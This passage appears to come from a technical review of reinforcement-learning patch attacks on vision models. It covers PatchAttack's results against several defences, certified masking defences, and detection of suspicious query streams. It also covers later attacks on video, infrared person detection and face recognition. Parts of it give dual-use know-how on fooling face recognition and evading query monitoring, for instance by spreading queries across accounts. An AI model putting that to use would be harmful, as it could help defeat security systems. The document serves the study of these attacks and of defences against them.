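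The defended network, Denoise-ResNet152, classified 61.6% of the 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. PGD, a standard white-box attack that changes every pixel slightly, brought this down to 45.5% after 100 steps. TPA brought it down to 1.6% with 4% patches and 1.3% with 2% patches, with fewer than 1,000 queries on average. (The second variant is the one that the paper mislabels "TPA_N8_10%".)

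MPA's plain coloured rectangles did even better. They left no image correctly classified and covered 0.48% of the picture on average, compared with 5.41% on ResNet50. On a 224-by-224 picture, 0.48% is about 240 pixels, or three 9-by-9 squares. TPA can't reveal a weakness to patches this small, because each of its patches covers at least 2% of the picture.

Targeted attacks gave a more mixed result:

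| Attack | Success, ResNet50 | Success, defended | Area, ResNet50 | Area, defended | Queries, ResNet50 | Queries, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPA, colour | 25.9% | 38.3% | 18.45% | 6.39% | 28,361 | 27,464 |
| TPA_N10_2% | 97.6% | 84.0% | 7.80% | 9.73% | 15,728 | 22,196 |
| TPA_N10_4% | 99.7% | 94.6% | 9.97% | 13.40% | 8,643 | 13,932 |
| TPA_N10_10% | 100% | 99.3% | 15.36% | 20.90% | 3,747 | 6,920 |

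Plain colours worked better on the defended network than on ResNet50, and textures worked worse. The texture attack, TPA, needed 41% to 85% more queries on the defended network, and with 2% patches it failed on 160 images, compared with 24 on ResNet50. Adversarial training may change which patterns a network responds to, which would make textures computed with an ordinary VGG19 less effective. But the defended network, a ResNet152, is also three times as deep as ResNet50, and Yang and colleagues report no results for an undefended ResNet152, so it is unclear how much of any difference is due to the defence.

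Yang and colleagues' result against Feature Denoising is best read as evidence that robustness to faint changes doesn't carry over to patches. They present it as the first defeat of this defence, and the accuracy figures support that, but Feature Denoising wasn't built to stop patches.

### Local Gradients Smoothing

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS, 2018) is a defence designed for patches. Patches computed by white-box methods tend to look like colourful static, with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels concentrated in one place. LGS uses these differences, or gradients, to estimate where the patch is, then reduces them in that region before the image reaches the network. In the paper's own tests, LGS held up better than the other defences it was compared with, even under an attack designed to get around defences that transform the input.

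Yang and colleagues tested it once, with a targeted attack on ResNet50 that used up to ten 4% patches. The attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 97.5%, and the average area covered rose from 9.97% to 13.25%, or from about 2.5 patches to 3.3. They don't report the number of queries, which probably rose too, since each extra patch needs a new agent.

TPA's textures probably evade the defences because they resemble real surfaces. The dictionary copies the statistics of photographs, so a patch of scales or fur need not have sharper contrasts than the scene around it. The attack can also adapt to a defence without prior knowledge of it. If it queries the defended system, a texture that LGS smooths away earns a low reward, and the agent tries others.

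*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found a similar weakness in LGS using different attacks. White-box attackers, who knew about the defence, bypassed LGS more easily when they added a smoothness term in computing their patches. According to the paper, this is because LGS depends on pixel-level inconsistency that only some patches have.

### A network trained to rely on shape

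If TPA works through texture, a network that ignores texture should resist it. Ordinary ImageNet networks tend to classify the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin as an elephant. To counter this bias, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer replaces each photograph's textures at random but keeps the shapes. A lionfish may have the surface of an oil painting or a brick wall, so a network has to learn the class from its shape.

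Yang and colleagues considered a network trained this way the best potential defence against TPA. Style transfer describes textures with Gram matrices, as the dictionary does, so the network had learned to disregard very much the kind of information that TPA adds. The patches also leave most of the object's shape visible. Yet the results were nearly those of an ordinary network:

| Attack | Result, ResNet50 | Result, shape-trained | Area, ResNet50 | Area, shape-trained | Queries, ResNet50 | Queries, shape-trained |
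|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPA_N4_4%, untargeted | 0.3% still correct | 0.5% still correct | 5.06% | 5.19% | 1,137 | 1,242 |
| TPA_N8_2%, untargeted | 0.3% still correct | 0.2% still correct | 3.10% | 3.17% | 983 | 1,031 |
| TPA_N10_2%, targeted | 97.6% success | 96.3% success | 7.80% | 8.36% | 15,728 | 17,443 |
| TPA_N10_4%, targeted | 99.7% success | 100% success | 9.97% | 10.31% | 8,643 | 9,229 |
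| TPA_N10_10%, targeted | 100% success | 100% success | 15.36% | 15.52% | 3,747 | 3,822 |

In all five comparisons, the attack needed slightly more area and queries against the shape-trained network than against ordinary networks. Most of these differences are no larger than the differences among ordinary networks. The clearest exception is the targeted attack with 2% patches, which needed more queries against the shape-trained network than against any of the four ordinary ones.

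Yang and colleagues call the result interesting but don't explain it. The network may still have used texture. It classified 73.7% of unaltered photographs correctly (the paper's text has 77.70%, probably a typo), slightly more than ResNet50's 72.8%. A network trained only on scrambled textures would probably do worse, so this one may also have been trained on ordinary photographs.

Another possibility is that TPA's patches contain shape as well as texture. A Gram matrix preserves small local structures, so a 45-pixel square may contain a recognizable piece of a spine or an eye. A third possibility is that training on fully restyled images prepares a model poorly for patches. Stylized-ImageNet images have misleading texture everywhere, whereas a patch puts a small, sharply bounded foreign region into an otherwise normal scene.

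PatchAttack does not test the target "lionfish" with textures from another class, which would help to separate these explanations. If those textures worked nearly as well, the class-specific texture would matter less than the paper assumes.

### Transformers and the training recipe

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and lets each exchange information with all the others, while a convolutional network first combines information within small neighbourhoods. Several early studies found transformers more robust to attack. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that those studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and trained the two differently.

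In one test, the transformer DeiT-S withstood TPA better than ResNet-50. The attack was untargeted and used up to four patches covering at most 10% of the picture. Under attack, DeiT-S still classified 47.7% of the images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. The models have about 22 million and 25 million parameters respectively, and both trained on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data. Without the attack, their accuracy was almost the same, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

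That looks like a clear win for the transformer, but the two networks had followed different training recipes. DeiT-S had trained with three kinds of altered photographs. RandAug applies random distortions, MixUp blends two photographs into one, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph onto another and divides the label between the two classes by area. Bai and colleagues suspected that this accounted for the gap, so they trained ResNet-50 with every combination:

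| Network | Altered photographs in training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under TPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug, MixUp | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
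| ResNet-50 | RandAug, CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| DeiT-S | all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

The most informative comparison is between the two networks that trained with all three. They scored 48.6% and 47.7%, so the transformer's advantage disappears. CutMix did most of the work, and it is easy to see why. A CutMix picture is very close to a picture under TPA, with a rectangle of one class on a photograph of another, and the label teaches the network to keep counting the evidence outside the rectangle. It costs nothing in ordinary accuracy. (Adding MixUp to CutMix lowered robustness from 49.1% to 39.8%, which Bai and colleagues don't explain.)

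These figures are a good guide to which network is more robust, but not to how many images a determined attacker could change. Yang and colleagues reduced an ordinary ResNet50 to 0.3% accuracy, compared with 19.7% here. The limit of four patches can't explain the whole difference, because TPA_N8_2% used an average of about 1.55 patches per image, so at most 14% of the images needed five or more. Bai and colleagues don't give their query limit, which may have been lower. When they allowed ten patches, the best ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 34.5%, and DeiT-S's fell to 28.9%. CutMix might only delay an attacker who has enough patches and queries.

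TPA may also be an unfair test of transformers. *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023), a survey, points out that most comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks use attacks designed for the latter. TPA's dictionary comes from a convolutional network, so its results may make DeiT-S look more robust than it is. None of these tests used a vision-language model, which matches images to free text instead of choosing among 1,000 fixed classes.

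### A guarantee against one patch

The evidence for all the defences so far comes from tests, and a better attack could overturn the results. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can change the answer on a given image, whatever the patch contains and however much the attacker knows. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a certified defence that works with any classifier. It covers the patch without knowing where it is.

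The defender first assumes a patch size, then lays out a set of masks such that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever it is. For a 2% patch, which is 32 pixels wide, and a grid of 6 by 6 masks, their formulas give a spacing of

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{224 - 32 + 1}{6} \right\rceil = 33$$

and a mask width of $32 + 33 - 1 = 64$ pixels. The defence then goes through these steps:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time under a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
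2. If they disagree, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all these doubly masked pictures give the same answer as the first mask alone, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the network classifies the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, no 2% patch can make the defence return a wrong label. At least one first mask hides the patch completely, leaving a masked clean picture that the network classifies correctly. A wrong answer therefore can't be unanimous in step 1. A wrong minority answer can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes, because once the first mask has hidden the patch, the network answers correctly under every second mask.

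To certify an image, the defender only has to check every pair of masks, which makes 666 pictures. With a vision transformer as the classifier, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet's test images against one 2% patch, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 83.9%. The certified share was 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide, or 8% of the picture, and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. These figures apply to TPA with a single patch of that size, even without running the attack. The check can fail even when no patch would work, so the other images aren't necessarily vulnerable.

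PatchCleanser's guarantee depends heavily on how well the network classifies masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to networks trained normally on traffic signs and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. After the networks were trained with masked images, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for ImageNet, 75.5% against one 2% patch, with a single round of masks. Its layout hides every possible patch under exactly $k$ masks, and when the predictions for the masked pictures disagree, the defence returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times. The paper's proofs cover how many masks this takes, but they don't rule out a patch that makes a wrong class also appear exactly $k$ times among the many masked pictures where the patch is still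 visible. So the 75.5% may not be a guarantee in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

### Why several patches are harder

TPA's targeted attacks on ResNet50 used an average of about four patches of 2% each, or 2.5 patches of 4% each, and the agents can place them anywhere. If two patches lie in opposite corners, no single mask can cover both. The correct answer may then never appear in the first round of masking, or it may appear but be rejected in the second, where most of the second masks still leave a patch visible. The proof no longer holds in this case, although the attack may still fail.

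PatchCleanser can be extended to $K$ patches by treating every combination of $K$ masks as one mask. Certifying an image then requires the correct answer under every combination of up to $2K$ masks. With the 36 masks above, the number of pictures to check grows quickly:

| Patches | Masks at once | Pictures to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 2 | 666 |
| 2 | up to 4 | 66,711 |
| 4 | up to 8 | about 41 million |

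Hiding too much of the picture is a bigger problem than computing time. Eight masks of 64 by 64 pixels can hide up to 65% of it, and few images stay recognizable under all such combinations. Of 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch that covers 2%.

More recent figures for larger patches are much lower. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to certify images that may already contain a patch, and it checks the same condition as PatchCleanser does for two patches. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images met this condition for patches 16 pixels wide, but only 15.6% did for patches 32 pixels wide, the size of TPA's 2% squares. The paper also tested two earlier defences, and neither could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, slightly larger than TPA's 4% squares. *MRCert*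 extends its theory to any number of patches but leaves tests with more and larger ones to future work. These defences' guarantees are therefore weak or absent for the three or four patches of a typical targeted attack.

### What the queries give away

An operator can also check the series of queries rather than each picture alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of past queries, since a black-box attacker has to submit many variations of one picture. Such a defence converts each incoming picture into a compact description and compares it with the stored ones. If two are too similar, the operator can refuse to answer or block the account. Their version used a trained network to produce the descriptions, while *Blacklight* (2020) uses short fingerprints computed from the pixels, which take less computation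 to compare. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight has cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

None of these figures is for TPA, but its queries should be unusually easy to recognize. While an agent searches for a place for a 4% patch, every query is the same photograph with one square changed. Any two queries differ in at most 8% of their pixels, the areas covered by the two patches. An average targeted attack with 4% patches submits more than 8,000 such queries. A detector that compares fingerprints of small pieces of the picture would probably flag the second one.

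Attackers can evade such detectors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the size and direction of their changes so that successive queries stay just below the similarity threshold. TPA can't make this adjustment, because it changes nothing outside the patches. The attacker would have to alter the whole photograph between queries, for example by shifting or recolouring it, and the rewards would then vary for reasons unrelated to the patch. Chen, Carlini and Wagner themselves introduced query blinding, a class of attacks that disguise queries. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, which defeats any detector that checks each account separately.

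A stateful detector may also flag honest customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical for hours and could set off the alarm. A simple cap on queries could also affect honest customers, and it offers less protection. A cap of 1,000 queries per picture would cut short most targeted attacks, but TPA's untargeted attacks with 2% patches averaged 983 queries.

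Coarser scores would also make the search harder. If the operator rounds them to two decimals, target-class scores of 0.0001 and 0.004 both come back as zero, so the agent in a targeted attack can't tell a promising placement from a useless one. Rounding would hinder an untargeted attack less, because the agent could still see the true class's score fall from 0.90 to 0.85. Even withholding the scores altogether didn't stop TPA in Chen and colleagues' label-only tests, though its patches there were much larger.

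## How has the idea been extended to several regions, video and infrared images?

Later researchers have used agents like PatchAttack's to place comments and logos on videos, to distort small squares all over a photograph, and to arrange gray blocks on infrared images of people. The best evidence that learning helps is that an agent placing comments beat random placement with the same number of queries. An agent trained beforehand on other images reportedly needed only 178 queries per image with its main noise filter, not counting the queries used for training.

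### Placing several comments at once

On some video sites, viewers' comments drift across the picture from right to left. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, used such comments as patches. (This is a different group from the one behind DevoPatch.) In place of a texture dictionary, they had an image-captioning model write the text from the video's first frame. The agent has the same design as PatchAttack's and trains from scratch on each video. For each comment it chooses a horizontal position, a vertical position and a transparency. The reward is

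$$r = \ln(1-y) - \lambda\,\text{IoU}$$

where $y$ is the victim's score for the true class and IoU is the area where comments overlap, divided by the total area they cover. An attack succeeds only if the victim gives a wrong answer and no comments overlap.

The overlap penalty is almost too small to matter. Chen, Wei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, so the penalty can't exceed 0.001, while lowering the true class's score from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.69 to the reward. The attack avoids overlap mainly by rejecting any arrangement that contains it. This would explain why the success rate changed by only four percentage points when they varied $\lambda$ from 0.00001 to 0.1.

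One agent places all the comments jointly, and a single reward covers the whole arrangement. Yang and colleagues designed MPA the same way, whereas TPA adds its patches one at a time. To choose the number of comments, Chen, Wei and colleagues attacked C3D, a video classifier, on one clip from each of the 101 classes in UCF-101, a collection of human actions:

| Comments | Choices per arrangement | Success | Area | Average queries |
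|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 68.3% | 4.1% | 9,084 |
| 3 | 9 | 72.3% | 5.5% | 8,089 |
| 4 | 12 | 79.2% | 7.3% | 7,005 |
| 5 | 15 | 79.2% | 8.9% | 7,292 |
| 6 | 18 | 73.3% | 10.0% | 8,233 |

Each added comment, up to the fourth, made the attack more successful and reduced the number of queries, presumably because more arrangements work. The sixth comment lowered success by six points and raised the number of queries by 13%. Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap, which becomes more likely as the frame fills up. The shared reward may also contribute, since the agent can learn little from it about which of 18 choices was bad.

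If a frame is 112 by 112 pixels, a common size for C3D, one comment has at least 1.5 million possible settings. Four comments placed jointly have more than $10^{24}$ possible combinations, compared with about 6 million settings in four separate searches. The agent still found working arrangements within a few thousand queries, so joint placement is practical for this many patches. Chen, Wei and colleagues didn't place the same comments one at a time, so their results don't show whether joint placement takes more or fewer queries.

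### Does the agent beat random placement?

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested an attack that makes random choices, which Yang and colleagues had not done, and gave it as many trials as their agent used queries. They also tried basin hopping, a search that alternates random jumps with local improvements. The other two victim models are LRCN and I3D-Slow. HMDB-51 is a dataset with 51 classes of human motion.

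| Videos and victim | Success, learning | Success, random | Success, basin hopping | Queries, learning | Queries, basin hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 90.1% | 68.8% | 65.8% | 4,273 | 10,473 |
| UCF-101, LRCN | 99.5% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 1,673 | 1,335 |
| UCF-101, I3D-Slow | 96.5% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 1,673 | 3,468 |
| HMDB-51, C3D | 91.2% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 3,122 | 6,358 |
| HMDB-51, LRCN | 99.0% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 980 | 1,617 |
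| HMDB-51, I3D-Slow | 99.0% | 98.0% | 91.1% | 949 | 3,453 |

(The 1,673 queries for LRCN on UCF-101 are probably a copying error. The same number appears for I3D-Slow, and the paper's text claims that learning saved more than 22% of the queries on LRCN, which would put the figure at about 1,040 or less.)

Reinforcement learning had the highest success rate in every test, beating random placement by 1 to 21 percentage points. It helped most against C3D on UCF-101, where random placement failed on almost a third of the videos, but helped very little where random placement nearly always worked. We would expect this pattern if learning matters only when few placements work.

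The comparison may favour the agent somewhat. If the random attack was given the agent's average number of queries for every video, it had fewer tries than the agent on difficult videos. All these attacks are untargeted, so they provide little evidence of how much learning helps when the attacker wants one particular answer.

### Stylised logos in place of textures

The video attack *LogoStyleFool* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has the closest equivalent to the texture dictionary. Its agent chooses five numbers: two for the position of a logo, one for its size, one for which logo to use and one for its style. The logos come from a public collection. To make a style for a targeted attack, the program starts with a small random image and changes it block by block until the victim model classifies an enlarged copy as the target class.

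Style transfer then gives the logo the colours and texture of this image by matching Gram matrices, while keeping the logo recognizable. The patch therefore has texture statistics associated with the target class, as TPA's patches do. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training photographs, but does need queries to make the styles. The reward is the logarithm of the target's score, minus penalties for large logos and for logos far from the corners of the frame.

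On UCF-101, this succeeded in 79% to 85% of untargeted attacks, with fewer than 1,000 queries on average, but in only 5% to 9% of targeted ones. Cao and colleagues therefore added a stage that adjusts the pixels inside the logo. This raised targeted success to between 31% and 58%, with an average of 23,000 to 33,000 queries and about 5% of the frame covered. Larger batches for the agent used more queries without improving success much.

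TPA's targeted attacks on photographs nearly always succeeded with up to ten patches, but rarely with a single small one. The logo attack also uses a single small patch, and its reward pushes that patch towards the corners, so a low success rate isn't surprising.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing*, kept the agent but used a random search over squares to make the styles and adjust the pixels. They compared this version with earlier attacks on 100 videos per dataset. For C3D on UCF-101, with 5% to 7% of the frame covered, the results were:

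| Attack | Targeted success | Targeted queries | Untargeted success | Untargeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack, coloured rectangles | 5% | 33,021 | 80% | 7,845 |
| Bullet-screen comments | 8% | 27,608 | 94% | 2,228 |
| LogoStyleFool | 44% | 22,994 | 94% | 4,662 |
| Tang and colleagues' version | 65% | 9,288 | 96% | 3,314 |
| *Sparse-RS* random search | 57% | 14,013 | 98% | 214 |

The random search has no agent and no prepared content, yet it came second in targeted attacks and first in untargeted ones, where it used about a fifteenth of the queries that the new logo attack needed. In the targeted test it fell short by eight videos out of 100, a gap small enough to be chance. The new attack had succeeded on only 11% of the videos before it began adjusting pixels, so most of its targeted success depends on the pixel search. This fits the earlier finding that controlling a patch's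 content matters more than choosing its position well. The logos do look more natural than random coloured squares, which was one of the aims.

Both video papers tested PatchAttack's plain coloured rectangles, so its 5% result isn't evidence against textures. Tang and colleagues also give PatchAttack's targeted success rate on ImageNet as about 10%. This figure is wrong for TPA, and they may have confused the success rate with the area covered.

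### Learning the pattern or the place

TPA's agent chooses a patch's content and position together. Two later attacks use learning for only one of these.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the patch's pattern. Stereo systems estimate distance by matching points between the views of two cameras, so there is no target class whose texture the attacker could imitate. Instead, the paper describes patterns by nine attributes, such as colour, texture type and how often a block repeats, which allow about 44,000 combinations. The agent earns a reward for the depth error that a combination causes. The best patterns for different victim models shared dense holes, repeated blocks and sharp textures, and they also worked on road scenes that weren't part of the search. In low light, the patterns caused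 wrong depth estimates on more than 40% of the patch's pixels in some tests, while patches computed pixel by pixel had almost no effect.

This is good evidence for searching among whole patterns but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning. With enough time, an attacker could try all 44,000 combinations on a few scenes, whereas trying all of TPA's 31.5 billion would be impractical.

In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) used learning to position a patch that attacks object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. A simple bandit method picks a place on a grid, using features such as nearby objects and local contrast to predict which places will work well. It earns a reward when the detector's confidence in its highest-scoring class falls. A separate search adjusts the patch's pixels,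 and the patch grows only when progress stalls.

On the detector YOLOv5, the attack suppressed that class in 77.5% of images, with a median patch area of 8.3%. Without the placement features, the rate rose to 78.9% on YOLOv5 and from 59.1% to 61.3% on the transformer-based detector YOLOS. The features evidently didn't help, perhaps because a patch that can grow and change its pixels doesn't need a carefully chosen position.

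The paper's other numbers may be unreliable. The text gives the median number of queries on YOLOv5 as 49, but a table gives it as 1,079. For a third detector, Faster R-CNN, the paper reports success on 89.7% of images but a typical fall in confidence of 0.075, although it defines success as a fall of at least 0.25.

### An agent that trains before the attack

PatchAttack trains a new agent for every photograph. Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, trained one agent on 80% of the validation images and tested it on others. Their attack, RLAB, distorts many tiny squares instead of pasting patches:

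1. Divide the picture into squares of 2 by 2 pixels. Measure how much a distortion in each square changes the true class's score, and rank the squares accordingly.
2. Let the agent decide how many of the most sensitive squares to distort, up to eight, and how many earlier distortions to remove. The second number must be smaller.
3. Submit the new picture. The reward is the shift in probability from the true class to other classes, or to the target class, divided by the increase in distortion.
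4. Repeat until the attack succeeds or reaches 3,500 steps.

The ranking determines where the distortions go, so the agent learns only how many to add and remove. Removing them lets the attack correct early mistakes, which TPA can't do once a patch is in place. The attacker picks a filter instead of using textures. The filter can add noise, change the brightness, blur a square or blank out pixels. The agent can also choose among several filters at each step.

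RLAB measures distortion by the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes to the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the noise filter succeeded on every image, averaging a distance of 2.48 and 178 queries. Targeted attacks on Inception-v3 also always succeeded, averaging 180 queries. Blanking out pixels took only 75 queries on ResNet-50, but the average distance was 13.58.

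However, the 178 queries probably count steps, not images submitted to the victim model. A 224-by-224 picture has 12,544 squares of 2 by 2 pixels, and measuring each square's sensitivity requires the victim's score for a separate altered picture. Ranking the squares once would therefore take about 70 times the reported total. Sarkar and colleagues say these measurements add little overhead because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. That is true for someone testing their own model, but not for an attacker who pays per query. If the attack measures every square at every step, 178 steps take about 2.2 million queries.

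The count of 178 queries also leaves out training. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the agent trained on about 40,000. If each took 178 steps, training took 7.1 million steps, or about 7,100 for each of the 1,000 test images. An attacker with more images to attack would need fewer training steps per image. Sarkar and colleagues list PatchAttack's 983 queries beside their 178, but the 983 include all the queries its agents used to learn. RIBA also learns during the attack and counts those queries.

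### Gray blocks on infrared images

An infrared camera records heat, so printed colours and textures do little against it. In *Infrared Adversarial Patch Generation Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the texture dictionary with plain blocks in two shades of gray. The group, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, attacked a version of YOLOv5 that detects people. As in RLAB, the agent was trained beforehand, here on 1,192 people in infrared images, and it was tested on 618 others.

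The agent moves across a 5-by-5 grid at a fixed place on the person's body. At each step it moves up, down, left or right and fills the new cell with one of the two shades, so it has eight options. The reward is the fall in the detector's confidence since the previous step, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the grid. A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward of each option. The agent can therefore place a block that lowers the detector's confidence only after others are added, which TPA's separate agents are not rewarded for doing.

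The patch lowered the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed people and false detections, from 95.7% to 45.4%. For 68.3% of the people, the detector's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.5. Filling the whole grid with one dark shade did this for only 33.0%, so the arrangement of the blocks accounts for about half of the success. The full grid is a square with sides about a quarter of the person's height. Zhou, Li and colleagues measure training in episodes rather than queries, so the number of queries their attack needs can't be compared with PatchAttack's.

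In physical tests, the attack's success rate was 75.8% indoors and 79.6% outdoors. Both rates are higher than in the digital test, but they come from 112 frames of three videos, and neighbouring frames of one scene are strongly correlated. The patches became less effective when the viewing angle changed. In the digital test, training the detector on attacked images largely protected it, raising its average precision under attack to 92.3%.

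## How was the method changed for face recognition, and what did that gain?

*Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) kept PatchAttack's learning rule but dropped its texture dictionary. Its attack uses the attacker's own face-recognition networks to compute a new pattern for every position it tries. On faces, its success rate was about four percentage points higher than PatchAttack's, and it used 50 to 109 times fewer queries per successful attack. Most of the reduction in queries probably comes from the attacker's networks rather than from the agent, which often had time for only a few updates.

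### Recognising one face among thousands

A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. To identify someone, the system compares the embedding $v$ of the new photograph with the stored embedding $v_k$ of each known person, using the cosine similarity

$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot v_k}{\|v\|\,\|v_k\|}$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Wei and colleagues built a database of 5,752 people from two public collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and CelebA. The system names the person with the highest similarity, and the attack uses the similarity as the confidence score.

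An untargeted attack on such a system, called dodging, succeeds if the system names any of the other 5,751 people, while a targeted attack, called impersonation, succeeds only if it names one chosen person. The system identified all the test faces correctly before the attack, so misclassified images don't complicate these results as they do PatchAttack's averages on ImageNet.

Unlike softmax scores, the similarities don't add up to one. If a patch lowers the similarity to the true person from 0.70 to 0.45, nobody else's similarity has to rise, and the system still gives the right name if the runner-up is at 0.40. The system in these tests also has no threshold, so it always names the best match, however weak. Rejecting weak matches would probably stop some of the impersonations, because the person the attacker chose can be the best match even with a low similarity.

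The attacks targeted four public networks (FaceNet, ArcFace34, ArcFace50 and CosFace50) and one commercial service. Each attack used a single patch of 25 by 30 pixels, which would cover 6% of a 112-by-112 picture. That is a common input size for such networks, but the paper doesn't state the size it used.

### A pattern works only near the place it was made for

Most earlier attacks on face recognition optimized either the patch's pattern or its position on the face and kept the other fixed. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), for example, used an evolutionary search to move and rotate an ordinary sticker. The positions that worked clustered in a few regions.

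Wei and colleagues ran two experiments on 1,000 face images to see how pattern and position affect each other. They first fixed the patch in various places and computed a pattern for each. The patterns tended to look like the part of the face they were on, but with its shape changed. For example, a patch near an eye looked like an eye, but not like that person's eye. They then tried each pattern, unchanged, at every permitted position. The positions that still worked were close to the original, and the score for the wrong identity fell as the patch moved away.

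The paper illustrates this with a few faces and gives no statistics for the 1,000, but a later test provides some figures. Shifting finished patches by 3 pixels reduced dodging success from 96.65% to 90.59% on FaceNet and from 72.09% to 56.91% on ArcFace50. A shift of 5 pixels reduced it to 79.24% and 53.11%. So a pattern weakens when moved from its place, but most attacks still worked after a shift of a sixth of the patch's width.

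PatchAttack's textures aren't designed for a particular position, which suits ImageNet, where an object can be anywhere in the picture. Face photographs are usually aligned, with the eyes and mouth in about the same place each time, so a network can learn to expect particular features in particular places. A pattern designed for one position can exploit this.

### Surrogate models in place of the dictionary

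The pattern has to suit each position, but tuning its 2,250 colour values by querying the victim would take too many queries. Wei and colleagues therefore set the colours using surrogate models instead. When they attack one of the four public networks, the other three serve as surrogates, and when they attack the commercial service, all four do.

Once the agent has chosen a position, the program computes the pattern in 150 steps. For dodging, let $f_i(x)$ be the similarity that surrogate $i$ gives to the true person for picture $x$, and $\rho_i$ the weight of that surrogate. The program tries to increase

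$$L(x) = \sum_i \rho_i\left(1 - f_i(x)\right), \qquad \sum_i \rho_i = 1$$

and at each step it updates a running direction $g$ and then the pixels inside the patch:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\|\nabla L(x_t)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The factor $\mu$ carries over part of the previous direction, which keeps the steps from zigzagging. Each step uses only the sign of $g$, so every colour value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. The larger $\epsilon$ is, the fewer and coarser the colour levels in the pattern. For impersonation, the program increases the weighted similarity to the chosen person instead.

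This leaves the agent to choose the position, the weights of the surrogates and the step size $\epsilon$. The weights matter because the victim may resemble one surrogate more than another, and a pattern computed mainly with the closest one is more likely to work.

The search is much smaller than PatchAttack's. In a 112-by-112 picture, the patch fits in 7,304 positions, before the program rules out those that would cover facial features. With 20 possible step sizes, that makes about 146,000 combinations, not counting the choice of weights, compared with about 31.5 billion for one TPA patch. But each query requires 150 gradient calculations on every surrogate, so a typical dodging attack on FaceNet, with 11 queries and three surrogates, requires about 5,000. The victim's operator cannot see any of these calculations.

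### One network, three distributions

PatchAttack's agent is an LSTM that makes its choices one after another. Wei and colleagues use a U-Net, a network that shrinks a picture to a compact description and then enlarges it again, so that its output has the same height and width as its input. It takes the face and returns one map $M_i$ for each surrogate. All three choices come from these maps:

- The position follows a categorical distribution, which gives each option its own probability. The program turns each map into probabilities with a softmax and averages them: $P_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{softmax}(M_i)$. It then sets the probability of forbidden positions to zero.
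- The weights follow Gaussian distributions, or bell curves. The program averages each map over all its pixels, and a softmax of these averages gives the mean weight of each surrogate. It draws each weight from a narrow curve around its mean and clips the results so that they add up to one.
- The step size follows another categorical distribution, over the 20 values from 0.01 to 0.20. A fully connected layer computes their probabilities from $P_{\text{pos}}$.

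Suppose the victim is FaceNet and the maps for ArcFace34, ArcFace50 and CosFace50 have averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. One sampled action might then go like this:

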